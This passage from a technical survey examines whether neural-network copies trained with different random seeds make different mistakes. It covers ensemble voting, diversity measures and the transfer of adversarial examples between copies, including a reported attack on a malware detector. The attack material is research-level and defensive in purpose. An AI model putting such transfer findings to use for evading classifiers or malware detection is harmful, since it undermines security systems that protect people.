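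Part of that trend came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with size even between unrelated representations. Wider layers raise the score that chance alone produces when the number of test items is fixed. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both, the paper shuffles which items go together, recomputes the score many times, and finds the threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

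(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. Another score measures the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which would be about 1 per cent for unrelated models in this test. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

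Researchers still dispute the interpretation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the local and global scores also differ in what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, treat the competing claims as stricter and looser criteria for alignment. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained copies reliably meet.

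Agreement about neighbours is weak evidence of whether an ensemble's networks classify inputs alike. In the example above, A's nearest neighbour changed while every label stayed the same, and two networks with identical neighbours can still draw the boundary in different places. Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues also compared models with different architectures and training data, so their trends are weak evidence of what happens when only the seed changes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* uses a measure closer to the labels and finds less sign of convergence. It reports that networks trained on the same dataset do not seem to reach a single solution, although networks from one family are much more alike than networks from different families.

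### Equal test scores and different rules

Tests on unusual inputs give more direct evidence that the networks learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, every copy is likely to learn to rely on the ink, and all of them will fail together on lesions without it. With underspecification, several rules fit the data equally well, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one a network learns.

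Fifty copies of the image network ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

Any two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Much of that increase reflects more mistakes, since accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9 per cent. By the earlier formula, copies with unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 42 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 93 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. Actual disagreement was 38 per cent of that level on ImageNet and 55 per cent on ObjectNet, so the copies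 were more independent on unfamiliar pictures but still shared many errors.

Pre-training on a much larger collection reduced the disagreement without removing it. Thirty copies of a larger network, all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, disagreed on 6 per cent of ImageNet and 25 per cent of ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine, where ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference.

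The clearest case of networks learning different rules comes from language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. On MNLI, the standard test, any two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time. Of the 9,815 examples in the test, 6,526 were classified correctly by all 100 copies and 526 were misclassified by all 100.

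The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to expose shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule often works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Examples | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test (MNLI) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
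| HANS, word-overlap rule gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – sentence with a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| – sentence joining two nouns with "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

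Some copies followed the word-overlap rule almost without exception, while others often took account of grammar. The standard test could not distinguish them because it contained too few examples where word overlap and grammar lead to different answers. A majority vote of the 100 copies would probably still follow the word-overlap rule, since the average copy was right on only 19 per cent of the swapped sentences. On passive sentences, nearly every copy failed.

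All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT weights, and McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if the pre-training differed too. D'Amour and colleagues later pre-trained BERT with five different seeds and found that the pre-training seed also affected results on tests of this kind. In this case the loss basins do correspond to behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study by Juneja and colleagues in which the copies that relied on word overlap lay in a different basin from those that generalised better.

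### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed an explanation of why copies learn different features and why averaging them helps. Ten copies of ResNet-34 had an average accuracy of 71.66 per cent on CIFAR-100, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85 per cent. Training the sum of ten such networks as a single large network gave only 68.88 per cent, so greater size does not explain the gain. Compensating for a few bad runs does not explain it either, since the copies were all about equally accurate.

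The theory applies to data in which each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. Its thought experiment uses two classes with two features each, which might be wheels and headlights for cars, and eyes and ears for cats. Of the car pictures, 80 per cent show both car features, 10 per cent only wheels and 10 per cent only headlights. Each car picture also contains one cat feature at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight slightly resembles a cat's eye. The cat pictures follow the same pattern.

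The network first learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which. If it learns to recognise cars by their wheels, it soon labels 90 per cent of them correctly, scoring the correct class well above the others. Those pictures then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10 per cent are too few for the network to learn about headlights, so it memorises the incidental noise in them instead. The finished network labels every training picture correctly but only 90 per cent of new ones.

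A copy trained from another seed has an even chance of learning headlights instead. The chance that all n copies learn the same car feature is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is a quarter for three copies and about 0.2 per cent for ten. With enough copies of each kind, the ensemble's average score gives the right class for nearly every picture. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for many classes and a two-layer convolutional network. In their result, a single network's error rate is about μ/2, where μ depends on the data, and the ensemble's is at most μ/100.

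The argument depends on averaging the scores. Suppose two copies have learned wheels and a third has learned headlights, and the picture shows a car's headlights but not its wheels, along with a trace of a cat's eyes. If the first two copies have also learned eyes, each gives "car" 0 and "cat" 0.1. The third gives "car" 1 and "cat" at most 0.1. A majority vote returns "cat", but the average is 0.33 for "car" and at most 0.1 for "cat". In this theory, a majority vote fails because it ignores margins, which are small when a copy lacks the relevant feature and is wrong, and large when a copy has the feature and is right.

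The theory explains why copies would get different inputs wrong (premise 2), but only for data with this structure. On artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, ensembles gained little or nothing. In one case a single network scored 92.1 per cent and the ensemble 91.7. Changing the seed is therefore not enough to make an ensemble better than its members.

Several experiments suggest that real photographs have multiple views. Heatmaps showed that ten copies of ResNet-34 relied on different parts of the same car pictures. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer, keeping only an eighth of its channels. On CIFAR-100 this cut the accuracy of one type of network from 76.12 to 69.21 per cent, but the ensemble's accuracy fell only from 79.63 to 78.20. They then trained single ResNet-34 networks to imitate the ensemble's scores instead of the plain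 labels. These reached about 73.6 per cent, and an ensemble of them did no better than the original ensemble. That fits the idea that the ensemble's scores, which include small traces of other classes, let one network learn most of the features that the ensemble's members had learned separately.

Later studies partly support the assumption. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) reports heatmaps in which non-overlapping parts of a car each contribute to recognition. But *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out that Allen-Zhu and Li give no way to work out which views a particular network used for a particular picture, which makes the theory hard to check on individual predictions. The features in Allen-Zhu and Li's examples are also visible parts, such as wheels, which a change of 0.03 per pixel value does not remove. An attacker may instead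 exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Copies that rely on different visible parts could still share these non-robust features.

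## When a majority vote gains from disagreement

Premise 2, that copies get different inputs wrong, applies to ordinary inputs as well as attacked ones, so researchers can test it without an attacker. The textbook argument for voting assumes that members err independently. Suppose there are two labels, and each of three members is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs, whatever the other two do. The vote is wrong when exactly two members are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

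3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to 10.4 per cent. The rate falls to 5.8 per cent with five members and 1.2 per cent with eleven, and it approaches zero as the ensemble grows. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, trace the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

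### Inputs that are hard for every copy

Independence fails when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of inputs are hard, and each member is wrong on 80 per cent of those, independently of the other members, but right on all the rest. Each member's overall error rate is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent, but the vote does worse. On a hard input, at least two of the three members are wrong with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, so the vote is wrong on 0.25 × 0.896 = 22.4 per cent of all inputs. With many more members, the vote gets almost every hard input wrong, and its error rate approaches 25 per cent.

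The error correlation measures how far this example is from independence. If two members have error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate if the two members fail independently, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both members are actually wrong on 0.25 × 0.8² = 16 per cent of inputs. The square root is 0.16, so ρ = (0.16 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.75.

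The errors of real copies are also far from independent. On CIFAR-10, each of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs mislabelled about 6 per cent of test images. If their errors were independent, two runs would both be wrong on about 0.36 per cent of images, but the runs' disagreement rates imply about 3.6 per cent, ten times as many. The resulting error correlation is 0.57, and the same calculation gives 0.57 for CIFAR-100 and 0.76 for ImageNet. Correlated errors also limit ensembles of language models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that when all members' errors are modelled as equally correlated, adding members never brings the error rate to zero.

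### What 60,000 runs show about single images

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the difficulty of individual images by training a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

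Almost none of that luck carried over to other images. Jordan split the test set into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. A new seed therefore changes which images a network gets wrong but hardly affects its long-run error rate.

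Of the 60,000 networks, for example, 36.2 per cent labelled test image 776 correctly and 60.7 per cent did so for test image 796. If success on one image were unrelated to success on the other, 22.0 per cent of networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right. The actual share was 21.8 per cent, which is close enough for the difference to be chance. Jordan found only a few pairs of images where success on one was related to success on the other, and the two images in each of those pairs look alike.

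This independence is between images within a run, so a network that happens to get image 776 right is no more likely than any other to get image 796 right. A vote across a test set would need independence between copies of the network, where knowing that one copy got an image wrong would not help you predict whether another did. Jordan's figures show that the copies are not independent in this way. When one copy gets image 776 wrong, that is evidence that the image is hard, which makes other copies more likely to get it wrong too.

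The error correlation between copies can be worked out from difficulty alone. Let ε be the share of runs that get a given image wrong, and let p be the average of ε over all images. Two copies with unrelated seeds both get the image wrong with probability ε², and averaging this over the images gives

ρ = Var(ε) / (p(1 − p))

where Var(ε) is the variance of ε across images. Take a test set of ten images, namely Jordan's two and eight that every run gets right. The average error rate is 10.3 per cent, and two copies are both wrong 5.6 per cent of the time instead of the 1.1 per cent expected under independence, so ρ is about 0.49. A variance can't be negative, so copies that differ only in seed can't, on average, have negatively correlated errors. They can't specialise in covering for one another, because each seed is drawn without regard to the others.

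Adding copies to a majority vote brings its result on each image closer to always right or always wrong. Under a strict majority, where more than half the copies must give the correct label, three copies get image 776 right 29.8 per cent of the time, down from 36.2 per cent for a single copy. They get image 796 right 65.8 per cent of the time, up from 60.7. With 101 copies, the figures are about 0.2 per cent for image 776 and 99 per cent for image 796. Voting improves accuracy on images that most copies get right and reduces it on images that most copies get wrong, so its overall benefit depends on how common each kind is.

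CIFAR-10 has ten labels, though, so the most frequent label can win with less than half the votes. Under this rule, called plurality voting, an ensemble can classify image 776 correctly. The correct label's 36.2 per cent is enough to win if the wrong answers split into 33 per cent "dog" and 30.8 per cent "deer", but not if 50 per cent of copies choose the same wrong label. Wrong answers do tend to coincide, as they often did among Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

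### Why copies disagree about as often as they err

Two classifiers with the same error rate may never disagree, or they may disagree on a share of inputs as high as twice that rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that copies of a network usually disagree about as often as each one errs, which is near the middle of this range. Networks that were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and differed only in their starting weights misclassified 33.7 per cent of test images and disagreed on 30.7 per cent. Nakkiran and Bansal had already seen this pattern in networks trained on separate data, but Jiang and colleagues expected copies trained on the same data to agree much more. Because the two rates are usually close, researchers can estimate a network's error rate without labelled test data by training a second copy and counting disagreements.

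Nakkiran and Bansal found that many images have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the differences roughly cancel over the whole test set. This rules out the simple explanation that every image is either easy, so that all copies get it right, or so hard that each copy guesses at random. If that were true, the two rates would match on every image, because with ten labels a random guess is wrong nine times in ten and two random guesses also differ nine times in ten.

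Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why the disagreement rate between two runs matches the error rate of a single run. A collection of runs is calibrated if, among the images that a share q of runs label "cat", a share q really are cats. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", two runs disagree on an image that 80 per cent of runs call "cat" with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent. If the runs are calibrated, 80 per cent of such images are cats, which a run mislabels 20 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent are dogs, which it mislabels 80 per cent of the time. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32 per cent. The same argument works for every q, so the two rates are equal overall. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of labels and show that the gap between the two rates can't exceed a measure of how badly calibrated the runs are.

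Calibration also limits what a vote can gain. A single run is wrong on 32 per cent of the images above, while a large vote always returns "cat" and is wrong only on the 20 per cent that are dogs. In general, for images with two possible labels that are correct in shares q and 1 − q, a single run errs on a share 2q(1 − q) and a large vote errs on the smaller of q and 1 − q. The vote's error rate is never higher than a single run's and never less than half of it. Both of the earlier examples violate calibration, in opposite directions. In the independent case, the correct label is certain but only 80 per cent of members give it, so a vote can eliminate error. On the hard inputs, 80 per cent of members agree on a label that is always wrong, so a vote increases error.

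Real ensembles gain roughly as much accuracy as calibration would allow. Jordan trained one set of networks without data augmentation and another on a fifth of the data. Both sets averaged 87.5 per cent accuracy, but the networks trained without augmentation varied more from one another. A large ensemble of these networks reached 91.2 per cent, removing about 30 per cent of the errors. The ensemble trained on less data reached 89.8 per cent, removing about 18 per cent. Extra variation between equally accurate members can therefore help an ensemble.

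Nobody has shown why copies should be calibrated, and they aren't always. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful. They also point out that checking calibration on a new dataset requires the labels the method was meant to do without. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs disagreed much less often than they erred. The runs too often gave the same wrong answer, which left fewer errors for a vote to correct.

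### Why disagreement alone predicts little

If disagreement helps at equal accuracy, it might seem that one could choose an ensemble by measuring how much its members disagree. The theory that encouraged this hope concerns numerical predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that if m members predict q₁ to qₘ, their average is q̄ and the true value is y, then

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

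When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared difference between their predictions and the ensemble's. Krogh and Vedelsby called this second quantity the ambiguity. If three members predict 8, 11 and 14 and the true value is 10, their average squared error is 7 and their ambiguity is 6. The ensemble predicts 11, so its squared error is 1. Since ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble's squared error can't exceed its members' average.

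*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) warns that people often cite this result as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and simple averaging. It doesn't guarantee a correct label. In the earlier example of three members with "cat" scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, suppose the picture is a cat, so the ideal score is 1. The average score of 0.433 has a squared error of 0.321, lower than the members' mean of 0.377, but the ensemble still labels the picture "dog".

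Wood and colleagues generalise the result to many other ways of measuring loss, with a suitable rule for combining the members in each case. Apart from the noise in the data itself, the expected loss of an ensemble is

average bias + average variance − diversity

A member's bias is the error left after averaging its predictions over many possible training runs, and its variance is how much those predictions change from run to run. Diversity is the members' spread around their combined prediction, and it reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed. In one experiment on handwritten digits, ensembles of small networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones but did worse, because the larger networks had lower bias and variance. When all the members come from the same family, as copies that differ only in their random seed do, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so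 copies that hardly vary from run to run have little diversity.

Wood and colleagues prove that no measure that ignores the correct label can determine how much a majority vote gains over its members. For example, three members might vote "cat", "cat" and "dog" on a picture. If the picture is a cat, one member in three is wrong but the vote is right, so the disagreement helps. If it is a dog, two members in three are wrong and so is the vote, so the same disagreement hurts.

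Even a measure that uses the correct labels can mislead if it compares members only in pairs. In each row of this table, three members choose between two labels, and each member is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs.

| Where the errors fall | Disagreement between two members | Error correlation | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 0 | 10.4% |
| On a hard quarter of inputs | 8% | 0.75 | 22.4% |
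| Exactly two members wrong on 30% of inputs | 20% | 0.375 | 30% |
| All three wrong on 10% of inputs, and each alone wrong on a further 10% | 20% | 0.375 | 10% |

The last two ensembles have identical disagreement rates and error correlations, but one vote is wrong three times as often as the other. In the 30 per cent case, every member's error coincides with exactly one other, which is just enough to make the vote wrong. In the 10 per cent case, either all three members are wrong on the same input or only one is, and the other two outvote it. The hard-input ensemble's vote is also wrong less often than that of the ensemble in the row below it, despite far less disagreement and twice the error correlation.

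Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity, all based on whether each member is right or wrong, with ensemble accuracy in four experiments. They came to doubt that such measures are useful for building ensembles in practice. According to Wood and colleagues' summary, no single measure did better than the rest. Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures on ensembles of three classifiers and found only two that tracked majority-vote accuracy reasonably well. One was the double-fault measure, which is the share of inputs on which two members are both wrong, and the other measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. Their success wasn't surprising, because both are indirectly tied to accuracy.

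Theisen and colleagues get further by dividing the disagreement rate by the members' average error rate. They compare this ratio with the share of the average member's errors that the vote removes. Without further conditions, they note, a vote can err up to twice as often as its average member, and the ensemble in the table that errs on 30 per cent is a small version of that worst case. They therefore require an ensemble to be "competent". For example, inputs that between 20 and 50 per cent of members get wrong must be at least as common as inputs that between 50 and 80 per cent get wrong, and the same must hold for every other such pair of ranges. The hard-input example fails this test, but the real ensembles they checked passed it. They prove that a competent ensemble never does worse than its average member, and that for k labels

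ratio ≥ share of errors removed ≥ (2(k − 1)/k) × ratio − (3k − 4)/k

With ten labels, the lower bound is (1.8 × ratio) − 2.6, which guarantees an improvement only if the ratio is above about 1.44. Seed-only copies fall short of that, with ratios of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on ImageNet in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs. The theorem therefore guarantees little more for such copies than that a majority vote does no harm. In experiments, though, the ratio tracked the improvement closely, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of the eight settings that Theisen and colleagues tested.

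They also found that networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly gain much less from voting. In their ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell below 1 only when every member fitted the data perfectly. It was high at the interpolation threshold, where Somepalli and colleagues saw decision regions fragment, and dropped quickly beyond it. Twenty-five copies of BERT, each pre-trained from a different seed and fine-tuned on seven language tasks, had ratios below 1 and gained little from voting on every task. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept their large gains because a tree stops growing once it fits its data.

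How evenly the members' averaged scores are spread over the labels is a better signal of which individual answers are wrong than how much the members disagree. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated a reviewer who could check 10 per cent of an ensemble's answers. The share of errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when the reviewer checked the answers with the most disagreement than when the reviewer checked those with the most evenly spread scores. One reason is that members can all be unsure in the same way, and then they hardly disagree.

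### Forcing networks to disagree

Many researchers have tried to improve ensembles by rewarding disagreement during training. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 574 ensembles, most with four members and all averaging their members' scores. They trained the members together and added a loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' outputs. They tried four definitions of difference and a range of strengths for the term.

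Rewarding disagreement improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61 per cent worse and had no significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49 per cent accuracy. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.10 per cent, and a strong one to 70.16 per cent. Penalising disagreement gave similar or better results in 74 per cent of 149 experiments with large networks, but it worsened results for small networks more often than not.

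Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks being right, and confident, about most inputs. Suppose four members each give the correct label a score of 0.95. Their scores can differ much more only if at least one of them falls, and the others can't make up the loss because no score can exceed 1. If one member drops to 0.35, the average falls to 0.80. Extra disagreement would be useful on inputs the ensemble gets wrong, but adding it only there during training would require knowing in advance where the errors will be. When Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which disagreement had risen most, they found that an ordinary ensemble would have labelled most of them correctly.

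Two further results support this account. Large networks that predict numbers benefited from forced disagreement, as expected, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Forced disagreement also did less harm to large classifiers when they were trained with a loss that discourages confident scores. The experiments measured accuracy only on unaltered and naturally shifted images, so they did not test whether forced disagreement helps against an attacker.

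Even when disagreement doesn't make an ensemble's members worse, choosing members for it can mean passing over stronger networks. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks, and some of the ensembles mixed architectures. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the members were equally good. Using stronger networks helped far more, although the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions.

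## Whether an attack on one network fools the others

Two copies of a network share many of their ordinary mistakes, but an attacker might still have to fool each copy in a different way. Premise 3 is that when an input is built to fool one copy, most of the others still classify it correctly. Researchers test this with transfer attacks, in which they build an input to fool one network (the source) and try it on another (the target).

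### Measuring transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, define two transfer rates. Let x′ be an image altered to fool the source, y its correct label, t a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, and F the target. Over a set of such images,

untargeted transfer rate = share of images for which F(x′) ≠ y

targeted transfer rate = share of images for which F(x′) = t

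Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of cats so that the source labels them "dog". If the target labels 30 of them "dog", 20 "frog" and 50 "cat", the untargeted rate is 50 per cent and the targeted rate is 30 per cent.

A plurality vote is easier to fool when the fooled copies give the same wrong answer. Suppose an attack on an image of a cat fools seven of eleven copies. If all seven answer "dog", "dog" wins by seven votes to four. If three answer "dog", two "frog" and two "horse", "cat" still wins with four votes.

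An average transfer rate does not determine how often a vote is wrong either, because the vote also depends on whether the same images fool every copy. Suppose attacks on one of eleven copies transfer to each of the other ten on 40 per cent of images, always with the same wrong label. If the same images fool all ten, the vote is wrong on 40 per cent of images. If each image fools exactly four of the ten, only five of the eleven copies are wrong on any image, including the one attacked, and the vote is always right.

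Published transfer rates are also based on different sets of images. Wang and colleagues use only images that every network labels correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes aren't counted as transfer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) divides by all the adversarial examples, including those that failed to fool the source. If an attack on 1,000 images fools the source on 800 and the target on 400 of those 800, this method gives a transfer rate of 40 per cent, while dividing by only the 800 that fooled the source gives 50 per cent.

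### Copies that differ only in seed

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, each to about 95 per cent accuracy. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that would make a network assign all 20 to a chosen wrong class. They made these patterns using one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested them on the rest. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the chosen wrong label, so the experiment measured targeted transfer.

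The paper plots the success rates instead of listing them, and describes the rates on the other networks as "similar or slightly lower" than on the attacked ones. Attacking more networks at once did not seem to improve transfer. A larger budget made the attack stronger against the attacked networks but did not help it transfer. Premise 3 fails badly here, because the other networks gave the same wrong label.

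The budgets were large, however, ranging from 0.25 to 1.0 in the l-infinity norm, and the paper does not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget allows a change of about 64 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the largest is enough to replace the picture entirely. Many programs for CIFAR-10 first divide the values by their standard deviation, about 0.25, in which case the budgets run from about 16 steps to 64. Even 16 steps is twice the change of 0.03 in the earlier cat example. A pattern that strong might add a faint image of the wrong class to every picture, and it would not be surprising if all ten copies responded to it. The experiment is good evidence that a new seed gives no protection against large changes, but it does not show whether a new seed protects against small ones.

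Attacks on a network's internal features worked on that network but hardly transferred to others, as Gupta and colleagues' theory predicts, though they occasionally succeeded in the first layer. If one network's features are a random rotation of the other's, the share of the damage that carries over averages about √(2/(πH)) in absolute value, where H is the number of features, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it. For the 512 features in the last layer of a ResNet-18, that average is 3.5 per cent. This poor transfer doesn't make a voting ensemble safer, because an attacker who submits pictures can change only the pixels.

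*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an earlier test on two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, trained with different starting weights and data orders. The attacks that most reliably fooled the network they were built on seemed to transfer least to the other. One attack that takes many small steps fooled its source network on more than 99 per cent of images, while the one-step fast gradient sign method fooled its source least often but transferred better. A likely reason is that many small steps let an attack exploit details of one network's decision boundary that the other lacks. This should not reassure a defender much, because an attacker who wants transfer can choose the one-step method.

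Transfer between seeds also occurs outside image recognition. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measures an attack by how many bytes of a file the attacker must change. Attacks developed on a copy trained with a different seed worked less well than attacks developed on the deployed network, but still worked. When the attacker trained several copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack worked almost as well as a direct one, so keeping the seed secret is a weak defence. Gupta and colleagues saw no such gain from extra networks, perhaps because their attacks already transferred almost as well as they could.

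### How much the budget matters

Wang and colleagues warn that the customary limit on pixel changes in transfer experiments, 16 out of 255, makes networks look more alike than they are. Changes that large can damage a picture so much that many networks mislabel it, even if they share no particular weakness. To check this, they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the altered images on three networks with other architectures. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that takes many small steps, and several attacks designed to transfer, including MEF and OPS.

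| Attack | Any wrong label, 16 steps | Any wrong label, 4 steps | Chosen wrong label, 16 steps | Chosen wrong label, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

PGD and OPS fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 95 per cent of images in all four settings, so weak attacks don't explain the low transfer rates. But the table can't show how much of the transfer at 16 steps came merely from damage to the image, because a smaller budget also leaves less room to exploit weaknesses the networks share.

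These rates would probably be higher for seed-only copies, which should resemble one another more than networks of different architectures do. But the seed-only image experiments used budgets of about 16 steps or more. So premise 3 is less clearly false for small changes than the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest.

### Why attacks carry over

Whether an attack on one linear classifier also fools another depends on the size of the attack and how similar the two classifiers are. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who moves an input a distance η, in the l2 norm, straight towards one classifier's boundary. It follows from the paper's result that the input moves η cos θ towards another classifier's boundary, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. Suppose an input is 1 away from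 both boundaries and the angle is 60 degrees, so cos θ is 0.5. An attack of size 1.5 crosses the first boundary but moves the input only 0.75 towards the second. An attack of size 3 moves it 1.5 towards the second boundary and fools both classifiers.

The angle between neural networks' gradients can be a misleading guide to whether an attack on one fools another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image networks were almost at right angles to one another, yet their decision boundaries lined up well on a plane through the same photograph. The gradient gives the slope only at the photograph itself, and the boundary lies some distance away.

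In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. They moved handwritten digits from MNIST in the direction of an attack on one network until that network's label changed. The average distance moved was 1.64 in the l2 norm. Along the same line, the second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. An attack that stops just past the first boundary can miss the second, but one that goes a little further will usually cross both.

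The boundaries were also close in harmless directions, such as toward the nearest digit from another class. For most pairs of classifiers, including pairs of quite different types, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one. This fits the finding by Somepalli and colleagues that retraining with a new seed preserves the broad layout of the decision regions. Differences between boundaries help a vote only if they are large compared with how far an attacker can move an input.

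Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many separate directions an attacker can use. Let α be the fraction of the best direction's effect that is enough to fool the network. If the loss rises in a straight line, the number of directions at right angles to one another that each suffice is at most

k = 1/α²

rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs. If the budget allows five times the necessary effect in the best direction, α is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions. Doubling the budget halves α and quadruples the number. The more directions fool each network, the more likely it is that some fool both.

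For two simple networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the shared directions fooled the source 99 per cent of the time and the target 89 per cent. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions and only 2 were shared, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63 per cent of the time. The attacks had a size of 5, equivalent to changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, and the formula implies far fewer shared directions for a smaller one.

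Attacks don't always transfer, even between two classifiers that are both easy to attack. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic classifiers were both accurate and both easy to attack, but attacks did not transfer between them. Premise 3 could therefore hold in some settings, though two copies of one network are much more alike than a linear and a quadratic classifier.

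### Fragile features that networks share

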